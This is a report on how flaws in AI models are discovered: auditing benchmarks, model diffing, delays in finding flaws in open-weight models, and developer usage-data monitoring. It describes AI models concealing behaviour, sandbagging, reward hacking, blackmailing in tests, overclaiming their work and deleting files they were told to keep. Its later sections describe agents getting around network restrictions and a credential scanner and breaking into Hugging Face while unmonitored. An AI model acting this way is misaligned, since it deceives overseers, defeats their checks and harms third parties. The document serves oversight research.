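In AuditBench, "black-box" means only that the investigator doesn't look at the activations, so its results don't show that outsiders can manage without the weights. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat is similar to what most APIs provide, but the three best tools all need more than that. Prefilling requires a service that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. For user sampling, the customer has to be able to end the prompt with the marker that opens the user's turn, which a chat service normally inserts itself. Text completion requires a service that accepts raw text with no chat formatting.

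A closed developer could offer all three without releasing its weights, but it can refuse or stop at any time. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights needs no permission. The most relevant comparison between an outsider with an open-weight model and a customer with a restrictive API may therefore be 58.0% against 35.5%, a much bigger difference than the white-box tools made.

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, shows how this kind of control can help. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably because the model's training conversations included such users. The investigator then varied the user's stated employer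 and saw the difference. With scaffolding, this worked in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both with the milder concealment.

The difference of more than 20 points probably overstates how much the extra control helps, though. None of the 13 sets combined ordinary chat with a second model writing 100 varied prompts, which any API customer could arrange. The nearest was Petri, which holds long conversations based on 106 starting scenarios. Most of those scenarios concern sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. Even so, in 41 of 64 runs Petri identified models that defer to mistaken users, compared with 17 for chat alone. Part of the gain from scaffolding may therefore come from the number and variety of prompts, but the experiment can't show how much. Most of the gain was also on document-trained models, which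 text completion suits particularly well because they learned from raw text.

### Comparing a model with its base

When the developer of an open-weight model also publishes the base model, the version before fine-tuning, outsiders can compare the two to find what the fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. It addresses a narrower question than what is wrong with the model.

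Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use a simple form of it. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For token v after a passage x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = score from the fine-tuned model − score from the base model.

They do this on ordinary web text unrelated to the suspected flaw. With their recommended settings, they take 1,000 passages and list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions. Then they find which tokens appear on the most lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes will give the word "cake" a slightly higher score even in a passage about something else. The change may be too small to affect what the model writes, but it shows up across 30,000 lists.

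They tried this on an open copy of the model from the Marks auditing game, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The original model's training had included 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. The highest-ranked tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "aluminum", each corresponding to one of the claims. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. By comparison, one of the four human teams had failed at the original game after tens of hours of work.

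Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor without the list would see "decimal" and "Tech" and still have to work out what was wrong, although the many variants of "AI" near the top would be a clue to the common theme. The choice of text also affects what an auditor can find. A claim about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

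The method uses the scores but not the activations, so a company could in principle support it through an API that gave customers scores for the whole vocabulary from both the finished model and its base. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the two kinds of access on AuditBench. A method that analyses the difference between the two sets of weights worked well on document-trained models but did little on demonstration-trained ones. A method that uses only the scores performed as well, and could be used without the base by comparing the model with one that had safety instructions in its prompt. As in AuditBench itself, using the model's internals brought no clear advantage.

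Outsiders can sometimes find misalignment from a model's answers alone. The methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of a closed Gemini model. But they missed a hidden assumption about gender that researchers had planted in a version of Gemma, because it rarely showed in the answers to the 1,000 test prompts. Outsiders can compare two versions of a closed model only while both are available, or if they saved the earlier version's answers.

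Diffing may be most useful for derivative models, because somebody who downloads a fine-tuned version of Llama from a stranger can usually get the original as well. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares ways of finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on) in such models. It includes tests on backdoors designed to evade particular methods. According to the paper, its own score for comparing these methods does not itself detect backdoors.

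Comparing a model with its base model can't reveal a flaw that the base model already had. To find such a flaw, an auditor might compare models from different families, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). The paper presents this as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which other methods then have to check.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so they can tell what auditors missed. In an ordinary model, nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

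Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Planting usually means a short burst of training on one subject, which changes a small and recognizable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning to make the traces less obvious, an older diffing method did worse, though theirs held up better. The auditors in these games also know there is a flaw to find, and Rosu and Wang found that this matters. When they rewarded an AI auditor for finding hidden behaviours, it learned to present conclusions it hadn't established, and they had to include models with no planted flaw to keep false alarms low.

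On the other hand, every AuditBench model was trained to hide what it does, while many natural flaws are easy to see. Auditors don't need special tools to expose a model that flatters everyone, and AuditBench's own flattering models were among those they reliably caught through chat alone. Experiments of this kind also can't show how long a flaw in a released model goes unnoticed, because the auditors have been told to look.

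Tests on natural behaviours are fewer, and their results are mixed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from models in ordinary use and asked AI agents to predict how editing the prompt would change them. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study tested only how well agents explained known behaviours, so the tools might still help find new ones.

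Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, have a more encouraging result. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this as

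R = (strength of the behaviour with limited training) / (strength with all parameters free to change).

They first tried it on five models with planted behaviours and five matching models without them. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two models in each pair, but limited fine-tuning distinguished them in all five pairs. They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When 5% of the adjustable parameters could change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that the model wasn't known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. The method also detected a tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress after several turns of conversation.

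Other researchers had already found both natural flaws by prompting. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but she has to suspect it before she can write examples of it. For now, the method looks more useful for confirming a suspicion, or for checking a model against a list of known flaws, than for finding something nobody has thought of. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with simpler methods in a realistic audit. They suggest that companies could adapt their existing fine-tuning APIs to support it, in which case outsiders wouldn't need the weights for this method either.

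Prompting is a poor substitute for reading a model's activations when looking for at least one kind of natural flaw. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for describing activations in words and found cases in which the model treated a conversation as a test without saying so. They confirmed this with independent methods. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass any number of black-box audits, which is a strong reason to want access to the activations. But in this case the developer's own staff had that access, and the model was closed.

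### What outsiders lack without the training data

An accident during the making of AuditBench shows what training data adds. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned the investigator's transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted and found that some models, after finishing an answer, went on to write the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with models that had been through the stronger concealment training.

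The researchers found the flaw by reading transcripts, which anybody with black-box access could have done. To explain it, they went back to the training data, where on average 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of test responses with the flaw fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

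An outsider with only the weights could have described the symptom and perhaps removed it with further training. She would have had trouble learning that a mistake in the data caused it, or which other models had learned from the same examples. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to this kind of information, which includes data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor can use it to see what the developer has already checked and then look elsewhere. Publishing the weights doesn't provide this information, which a company can share with evaluators while keeping the model private.

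Outsiders can recover some of the missing training data. The AuditBench model that favoured Anthropic staff revealed part of its training data when it wrote the user's messages, and Diff Mining found traces of training documents that the auditor never saw. In one test, on a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and computer code, Diff Mining also found a group of fragments in capital letters that came from the training documents' headings.

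## How long have flaws in released open models gone unnoticed?

The best evidence of how long discovery takes after a real release comes from flaws that people have since found in open-weight models, because auditing experiments can't measure this. There are only a few cases with known dates, excluding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to help with something harmful), which count as misuse.

### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

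DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026). Eight days later, *The Guardian* reported that DeepSeek's chatbot worked well until asked about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Another problem, which affected people who weren't asking about politics, took much longer to come out.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test in which the security company gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks under 121 different system prompts. The plainest prompt called the model a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added who or what the code was for. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another AI model score the security of the answers. With the plain prompt, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2% when the prompt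 said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

A programmer who got vulnerable code had little reason to suspect anything, since about one answer in five was vulnerable anyway. A tester would need roughly 400 answers to each prompt to have a good chance of telling a 27.2% vulnerability rate from a 19% one, and would first have to think of comparing those two prompts.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. It comes from 250 answers, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The study tried about 120 alternatives to the plain prompt, so chance could produce some differences of that size. But several politically sensitive terms had the same effect, and Tom's Hardware reported a figure of 42.1% for code supposedly meant for Islamic State, which is too high to be explained by chance.

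The *Washington Post* first reported the flaw on 16 September 2025, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). That was 239 days after R1's release. CrowdStrike published its full account 304 days after the release.

Researchers had been studying R1 in the meantime, and Casper and colleagues cite it as a release that made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. CrowdStrike says that political biases were to some extent easy to anticipate, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the *Post* that people had worried about this "largely without evidence". But apparently nobody had published a test large enough to detect the flaw.

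CrowdStrike used the weights only to run R1 without any filters that DeepSeek might have added to its app or API. It also found that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task. Because there was no outside filter, the refusals had to come from the model itself. CrowdStrike did not look at activations and could only guess at the cause of the insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to comply with Chinese law may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected its work in general.

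### A prize for finding flaws

To speed up the discovery of flaws, OpenAI opened a public challenge with a $500,000 prize fund on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss-20b, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. It was looking for new flaws such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), dated 27 August, counts more than 5,900 participants and 600 entries.

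Many of the leading entries dealt with misuse. The MCML team, which placed in the top 20, studied ways around the model's guardrails. At the closing symposium, Charles Ye and a colleague showed that the model would follow an invented policy (for instance, that anyone with a lucky coin may have restricted information) if the prompt presented it as the model's own reasoning. A classifier they trained on the activations also labelled the forged text as the model's reasoning. Durner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the trick also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Durner's own entry, which received an honourable mention, was closer to misalignment. It studied "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model underperforms when it appears to recognize a test.

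The clearest case of misalignment comes from Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), whose *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* describes work for the challenge. They gave gpt-oss-20b a folder of ten files, three of them important, and asked it to try its best to delete 90% of the files without deleting important ones. It could safely delete only seven. In two of three arrangements of the file names, it deleted important files in all ten runs, and in the third it did so in one run of ten. When they asked it to delete "most of the files" instead, the problem disappeared. They found this using only prompts, but for another flaw, in which the model repeats itself forever, they also changed how it chooses each next token.

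Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, found that in Hausa, a West African language with over 100 million speakers, the model described a common insecticide and a rat poison as good to eat. The sample answers suggest that it mistook one name for a plant and the other for a locust, so this may be ignorance of Hausa more than misalignment. The error came up every time he tested it on the public website, so any Hausa speaker who asked about these products could have found it the day the model was released.

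Activations from gpt-oss-20b have been more useful for explaining the model's behaviour than for discovering it. In November 2026, 15 months after the model's release, *Breaking Bad* (2026) used activations to study reward hacking in several models. In gpt-oss-20b, an internal signal that a task is going badly grew stronger with each failed attempt.

### Official and independent tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some Chinese models after release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Journalists had noticed this problem in January, so the evaluation quantified a known flaw.

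CAISI was much quicker with a later model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* came out 36 days after the model. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, but in English it agreed with only 7%. Whether this is misalignment depends on what Moonshot intended, since Chinese law restricts what chatbots may say.

Most official testing concerns dangers other than misalignment. CAISI's published results for Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, cover its hacking skills, and NIST's summary of its GLM-5.2 tests covers capabilities, safeguards and security. Agarwal (2026) set out to fill the gap with *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, published 14 days after Moonshot released the weights. In a test scenario that offered a chance to blackmail someone, the model did so in 4% of runs through Moonshot's own service and 22–26% through another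 host. The runs through the other host had the model's reasoning switched off and lacked Moonshot's filter, so the audit can't separate the two effects. The model's output also usually identified the scenario as a test, which makes either figure a poor guide to ordinary use.

Results can differ between hosts even when testers try to keep everything else the same. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents claim to have done more than they have. On one measure, the same DeepSeek model scored 61% on Baidu's servers and 42% on Novita's. There were 50 runs on each host, so some of the difference may be chance, but the difference helps explain why developers want flaw reports to include how the user accessed the model.

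### What the dates show

| Model and flaw | Released | Published | Delay (days) | Finder | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 avoids Chinese political topics | 20 Jan 2025 | 28 Jan 2025 | 8 | Newspaper | Prompts to DeepSeek's chatbot |
| DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code after sensitive terms | 20 Jan 2025 | 16 Sep 2025 | 239 | Security company | Prompts to the unfiltered model |
| gpt-oss-20b deletes important files to reach a target | 5 Aug 2025 | 28 Sep 2025 | 54 | University group | Prompts to a downloaded copy |
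| gpt-oss-20b recommends poisons as food in Hausa | 5 Aug 2025 | Oct 2025 | 57–87 | One academic | Prompts to a public website |
| Kimi K2 Thinking repeats party talking points in Chinese | 6 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 | US government | Prompts |
| Kimi K3 blackmails in a test scenario | 27 Jul 2026 | 10 Aug 2026 | 14 | Independent auditor | Prompts to hosted copies |
| Qwen3.8-27B overstates its work | Aug 2026 | Sep 2026 | 1–60 | Research group | Prompts to hosted copies |

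The median delay is between 36 and 54 days, depending on the exact dates for Qwen. In all seven cases in the table, the finders relied on prompts rather than on reading activations. Open weights still helped some of them by letting them avoid the developer's filters or choose their own host.

Seven cases are too few to give a typical time to discovery. Publication also comes after discovery, sometimes by weeks. Lin and colleagues were working to the challenge's deadline, so they had probably found the file-deletion problem by late August, about a month before the date in the table. Agarwal wrote to Moonshot four days before he published.

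A bigger problem is that the table leaves out flaws nobody has found yet, which makes recent models look better than they should. By early December 2026, Kimi K3's weights had been public for about 130 days. If the model has a flaw that takes 239 days to find, as R1's did, that flaw can't be in the table yet.

The short delays also mostly come from people who tested a new model straight away, in two cases for OpenAI's challenge. They show that outsiders can find flaws within weeks when they look early. R1's insecure code still took eight months to find, even though people had half expected the flaw and R1 was one of the most closely watched open-weight models of its year.

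### Many eyes

Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, about how volunteers built the Linux operating system, is the source of a maxim open-source programmers use for the benefits of letting everyone look: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about AI in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, saying that open release widens the pool of evaluators who can identify critical safety flaws. Some of these researchers work at Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models.

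Raymond's maxim is partly about what happens after someone finds a bug. In the essay, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, says that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder. On this reading, a crowd helps most with confirming and fixing bugs.

Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) estimated in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* that security flaws in open-source code last about four years on average before someone fixes them. The average was about two years for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. These averages leave out flaws that nobody has fixed. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which fits a constant rate of discovery. If flaws in AI models followed the same distribution with a four-year average, people would find about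 22% of them in the first year.

The usual explanation is that people can inspect an open release but may not do so. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory, was in released versions of OpenSSL for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. A large share of the world's websites depended on that code, but the project had only one full-time developer. Each company that used it could assume that others were checking.

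Software bugs are only a loose comparison for flaws in AI models. A programmer can sometimes spot a bug by reading the code, but nobody can find a flaw by reading a model's billions of numbers. However, someone with no programming skill can notice that a chatbot is recommending rat poison. So obvious flaws probably surface faster in AI models than in software, while flaws that show up only as a change in averages, like R1's, may go unnoticed for just as long as software bugs.

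### Where people look

Some open models are downloaded far less than others. According to NIST, a month after its release Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. A flaw in a model with fewer users does less harm, but there are also fewer people who might notice it.

Most users aren't searching for flaws. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members valued privacy, reliability, freedom from censorship and the chance to experiment. Those who experiment may well stumble on odd behaviour but may not stay with a model long enough to investigate it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research describing users as nomads who move on when a better model appears.

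Researchers also tend to test certain kinds of models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Earlier researchers had to have demonstrated the kind of misalignment being studied in each family. Models in the main selection also had to have between 4 and 70 billion parameters and a "dense" design, which uses every parameter for every token. For Meta and Mistral, this meant testing a weaker model than the flagship. Rules like these make studies cheaper and easier to compare, but they would exclude R1, Kimi K3 and gpt-oss, the models behind most of the cases in the table.

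There are too many derivative models for anyone to check them all, but a finding about one model can help people decide where to look next. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller, Llama-based model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and the model often showed the same biases in a more extreme form.

### AI auditors

AI is greatly reducing the human work needed to look for flaws. CrowdStrike could score 30,250 answers because a model did the scoring. On a sample of 85 that a person also scored, the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Agarwal ran thousands of tests on Kimi K3 and published the results as sole author. AI can also write the test prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. It did better than human testers on one set of attacks, though the paper warns against concluding that it is better in general. *Learning-Based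 Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated search found reward hacking and a model that discussed behaving differently when unmonitored.

Closed developers can use the same tools, and GPT-Red's targets were OpenAI's own models. Outsiders probably gain more, because they are shortest of labour and can run as many tests on an open-weight model as they can pay for. Someone still has to decide which models to test and what to test for. CrowdStrike's AI judge, for example, would have been no use if nobody had thought to put Tibet in the prompt.

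Outside auditors may also come to rely on the same few commercial models as judges, and so share their blind spots. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's transcripts and concluded that the model had recognized the test in every one. An OpenAI judge agreed on 93 and an Anthropic judge on 73. After Agarwal used OpenAI's API for tests of biological knowledge, OpenAI revoked his key for prohibited biological use, so a closed developer's misuse rules interrupted an audit of another developer's open-weight model.

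## What does usage data show a closed developer, and what does it miss?

An outside auditor has to think of a test before running it, which is partly why R1's insecure code went unnoticed for eight months. The developer of a closed model can also search its usage data. In 2026, OpenAI published several accounts of what it found this way and what it missed. OpenAI chose which cases to describe, so the accounts show what usage data can do but not how often it works.

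### Looking for unhappy users

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for problems that nobody has thought to test for. The idea is that people react when a model lets them down, even if they can't say what went wrong. The search works like this:

1. AI models acting as judges read past conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse.
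2. In each of these, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain the change.
3. If so, the judge describes the problem and quotes the evidence for it.
4. AI models group similar cases and summarize them, so that staff can see patterns.

In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do. The user waited for hours before it admitted this. In another, someone made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT did not check what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote a macro that deleted entire rows. The user later reported that all the data was gone. Sheahan points out that this mistake would have been hard to detect without the complaint. OpenAI has a record of the conversation but not of what happened on the user's computer.

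Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. This helps a developer find breaches, but searching only those conversations could still miss most of them. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations and 1% of the others contain a breach (both numbers are invented). Then 2% of the conversations flagged for worsening mood would contain a breach, and about 90% of all breaches would be in conversations that weren't flagged.

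Better judges make fewer mistakes on the conversations they examine. On a set of examples labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's older o3 model, with fewer false alarms, and o3 did better than o1. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, hadn't been good enough for this work. OpenAI had held records of this kind for years, but until recently it had no cheap way to read them with much understanding.

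Nobody told the judges what to look for, yet the patterns they found matched known differences between models. For example, they found GPT-5's tone less colloquial than GPT-4o's, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. This is a good sign that the method works. But users had already made similar comments on social media, and Sheahan doesn't report how many flaws the search found before anyone else did, or how much earlier it found them.

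### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI also uses its records to look for flaws before it releases a model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the method. Researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's answer and have the new model write its own. They then search the new answers for misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be after release.

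They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they recorded predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance. Across all the releases they studied, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour really occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger.

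Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, but almost 100% of the examples from standard benchmarks. Kimi K3 seemed to recognise its outside auditor's blackmail scenario as a test every time.

OpenAI says the replays would have revealed one new kind of misalignment before release, the only one it identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". However, OpenAI made its GPT-5.1 predictions retrospectively, so the method didn't keep this flaw from reaching users.

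Outsiders can partly copy the method. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Anyone could do the same with an open-weight model without asking permission. On this evidence, private records give a closed developer only a fairly modest advantage for flaws common enough to measure.

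### Conversations that nobody can search

Both studies covered only ChatGPT users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People who opt out may use ChatGPT differently, perhaps because they're asking about their health or confidential work. If a flaw shows up mainly in such conversations, OpenAI could underestimate it badly.

Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer doesn't retain their prompts or the model's answers, which a hospital or law firm has good reason to want. The developer can still run automatic checks while the model is answering, but it can't search past conversations when someone discovers a new flaw to find out when the flaw began or how many people it affected. The customer has to keep and search those records itself, much like a company running an open-weight model on its own servers.

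Rare flaws are also hard to find because a sample of conversations may not contain any examples. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a flaw appears once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. A company with ten million conversations a day would record about one example daily, but it would have to examine every conversation to be sure of finding it, and a single odd answer is easy to dismiss.

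Searching for unhappy users also works badly when the flaw makes people happy. Many people enjoy flattery like GPT-4o's, and their mood might worsen only much later, if at all, and perhaps not while they were talking to ChatGPT. The judges sometimes found problems that the user seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations they had already picked out because the user's mood had worsened.

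R1's insecure code would have been just as hard to find this way, because the programmers who received it had no reason to be annoyed. A company with millions of conversations would have more than enough data to detect the difference CrowdStrike found, but somebody would have to think of comparing code written for different purposes.

### The goblins

Sometimes a developer notices a flaw in its model through usage data and does not fix it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began examining the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

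This didn't seem alarming at the time. When GPT-5.4 came out a few months later, users and staff noticed many more of these creatures, and OpenAI looked again. It found that 66.7% of the mentions of goblins came when the user had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, though that personality accounted for only 2.5% of all responses. Goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

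From that, the researchers knew where to look in the training data. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to answers in other styles. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also tended to mention goblins, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to keep them out of its answers.

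An outsider with the weights could have counted how often the model mentioned goblins, but only OpenAI could see which users were getting those mentions and check the training rewards behind them. OpenAI still took about four months to get from the first measurement to the cause, mainly because nobody had thought the problem was worth pursuing. A developer could easily neglect a more serious flaw that grows as gradually, such as a slight tendency to agree with users, for the same reason.

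### Watching a model work for hours

Usage data is also valuable when a developer's own staff try out a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group at OpenAI used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Restrictions kept the model off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the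 post, but other contestants had already seen it and went on to use the method.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI notes that each step in a case like this can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. A monitor that checks one action at a time may therefore approve every step.

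OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews entire sessions. When the company replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that monitored use can reveal flaws that tests miss. But a developer can benefit from such monitoring without keeping a model closed permanently. A company that plans to publish a model's weights could first monitor its own staff using the model, and would lose this source of information only after the release.

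### The Hugging Face intrusion

The day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Readers can trace who knew what from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

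| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, AI agents start leaving each other messages on an internal server, then reach the internet | An OpenAI team, in late May |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test probe OpenAI's internal network | OpenAI's security software; staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team |
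| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, not knowing whose AI is responsible | The public |
| 19 July | Agents take over more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security software; staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests with the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
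| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI tools found the attack in the company's security records. Staff then wanted an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions, but the commercial models they tried refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own servers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

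On 17 July, the day after the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI says in the technical report that it asked as a customer. It learned three days later that its own models were responsible, after an alert about a different part of their activity led it to stolen Hugging Face credentials. By then Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so Hugging Face might have worked out the source by itself.

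OpenAI had the records it needed to find out much earlier. The agents wrote down their reasoning, and in some cases they wrote that they were attacking another company, probably without permission. Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read this kind of reasoning in most of its staff's use of coding agents and in many training runs, but it acknowledges that it did not run them on these tests. An employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was "not monitored by default".

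OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this sort of behaviour. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

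More monitoring would not have solved the whole problem, though. People at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June, staff traced the suspicious network activity to the hacking test and found the agents were using the server to send messages, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. The leaders who dealt with the crash in early July didn't realize how important the messages were. Most of the delay therefore came after discovery, while the people who had noticed something strange and those who could have acted on it failed to put the evidence together.

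OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause whatever set it off. This rule would have reversed the decision of 27 June if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

OpenAI chose to publish the technical report. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at the company and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Outside reviewers also found gaps in the monitoring of AI models at other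 times in 2026.

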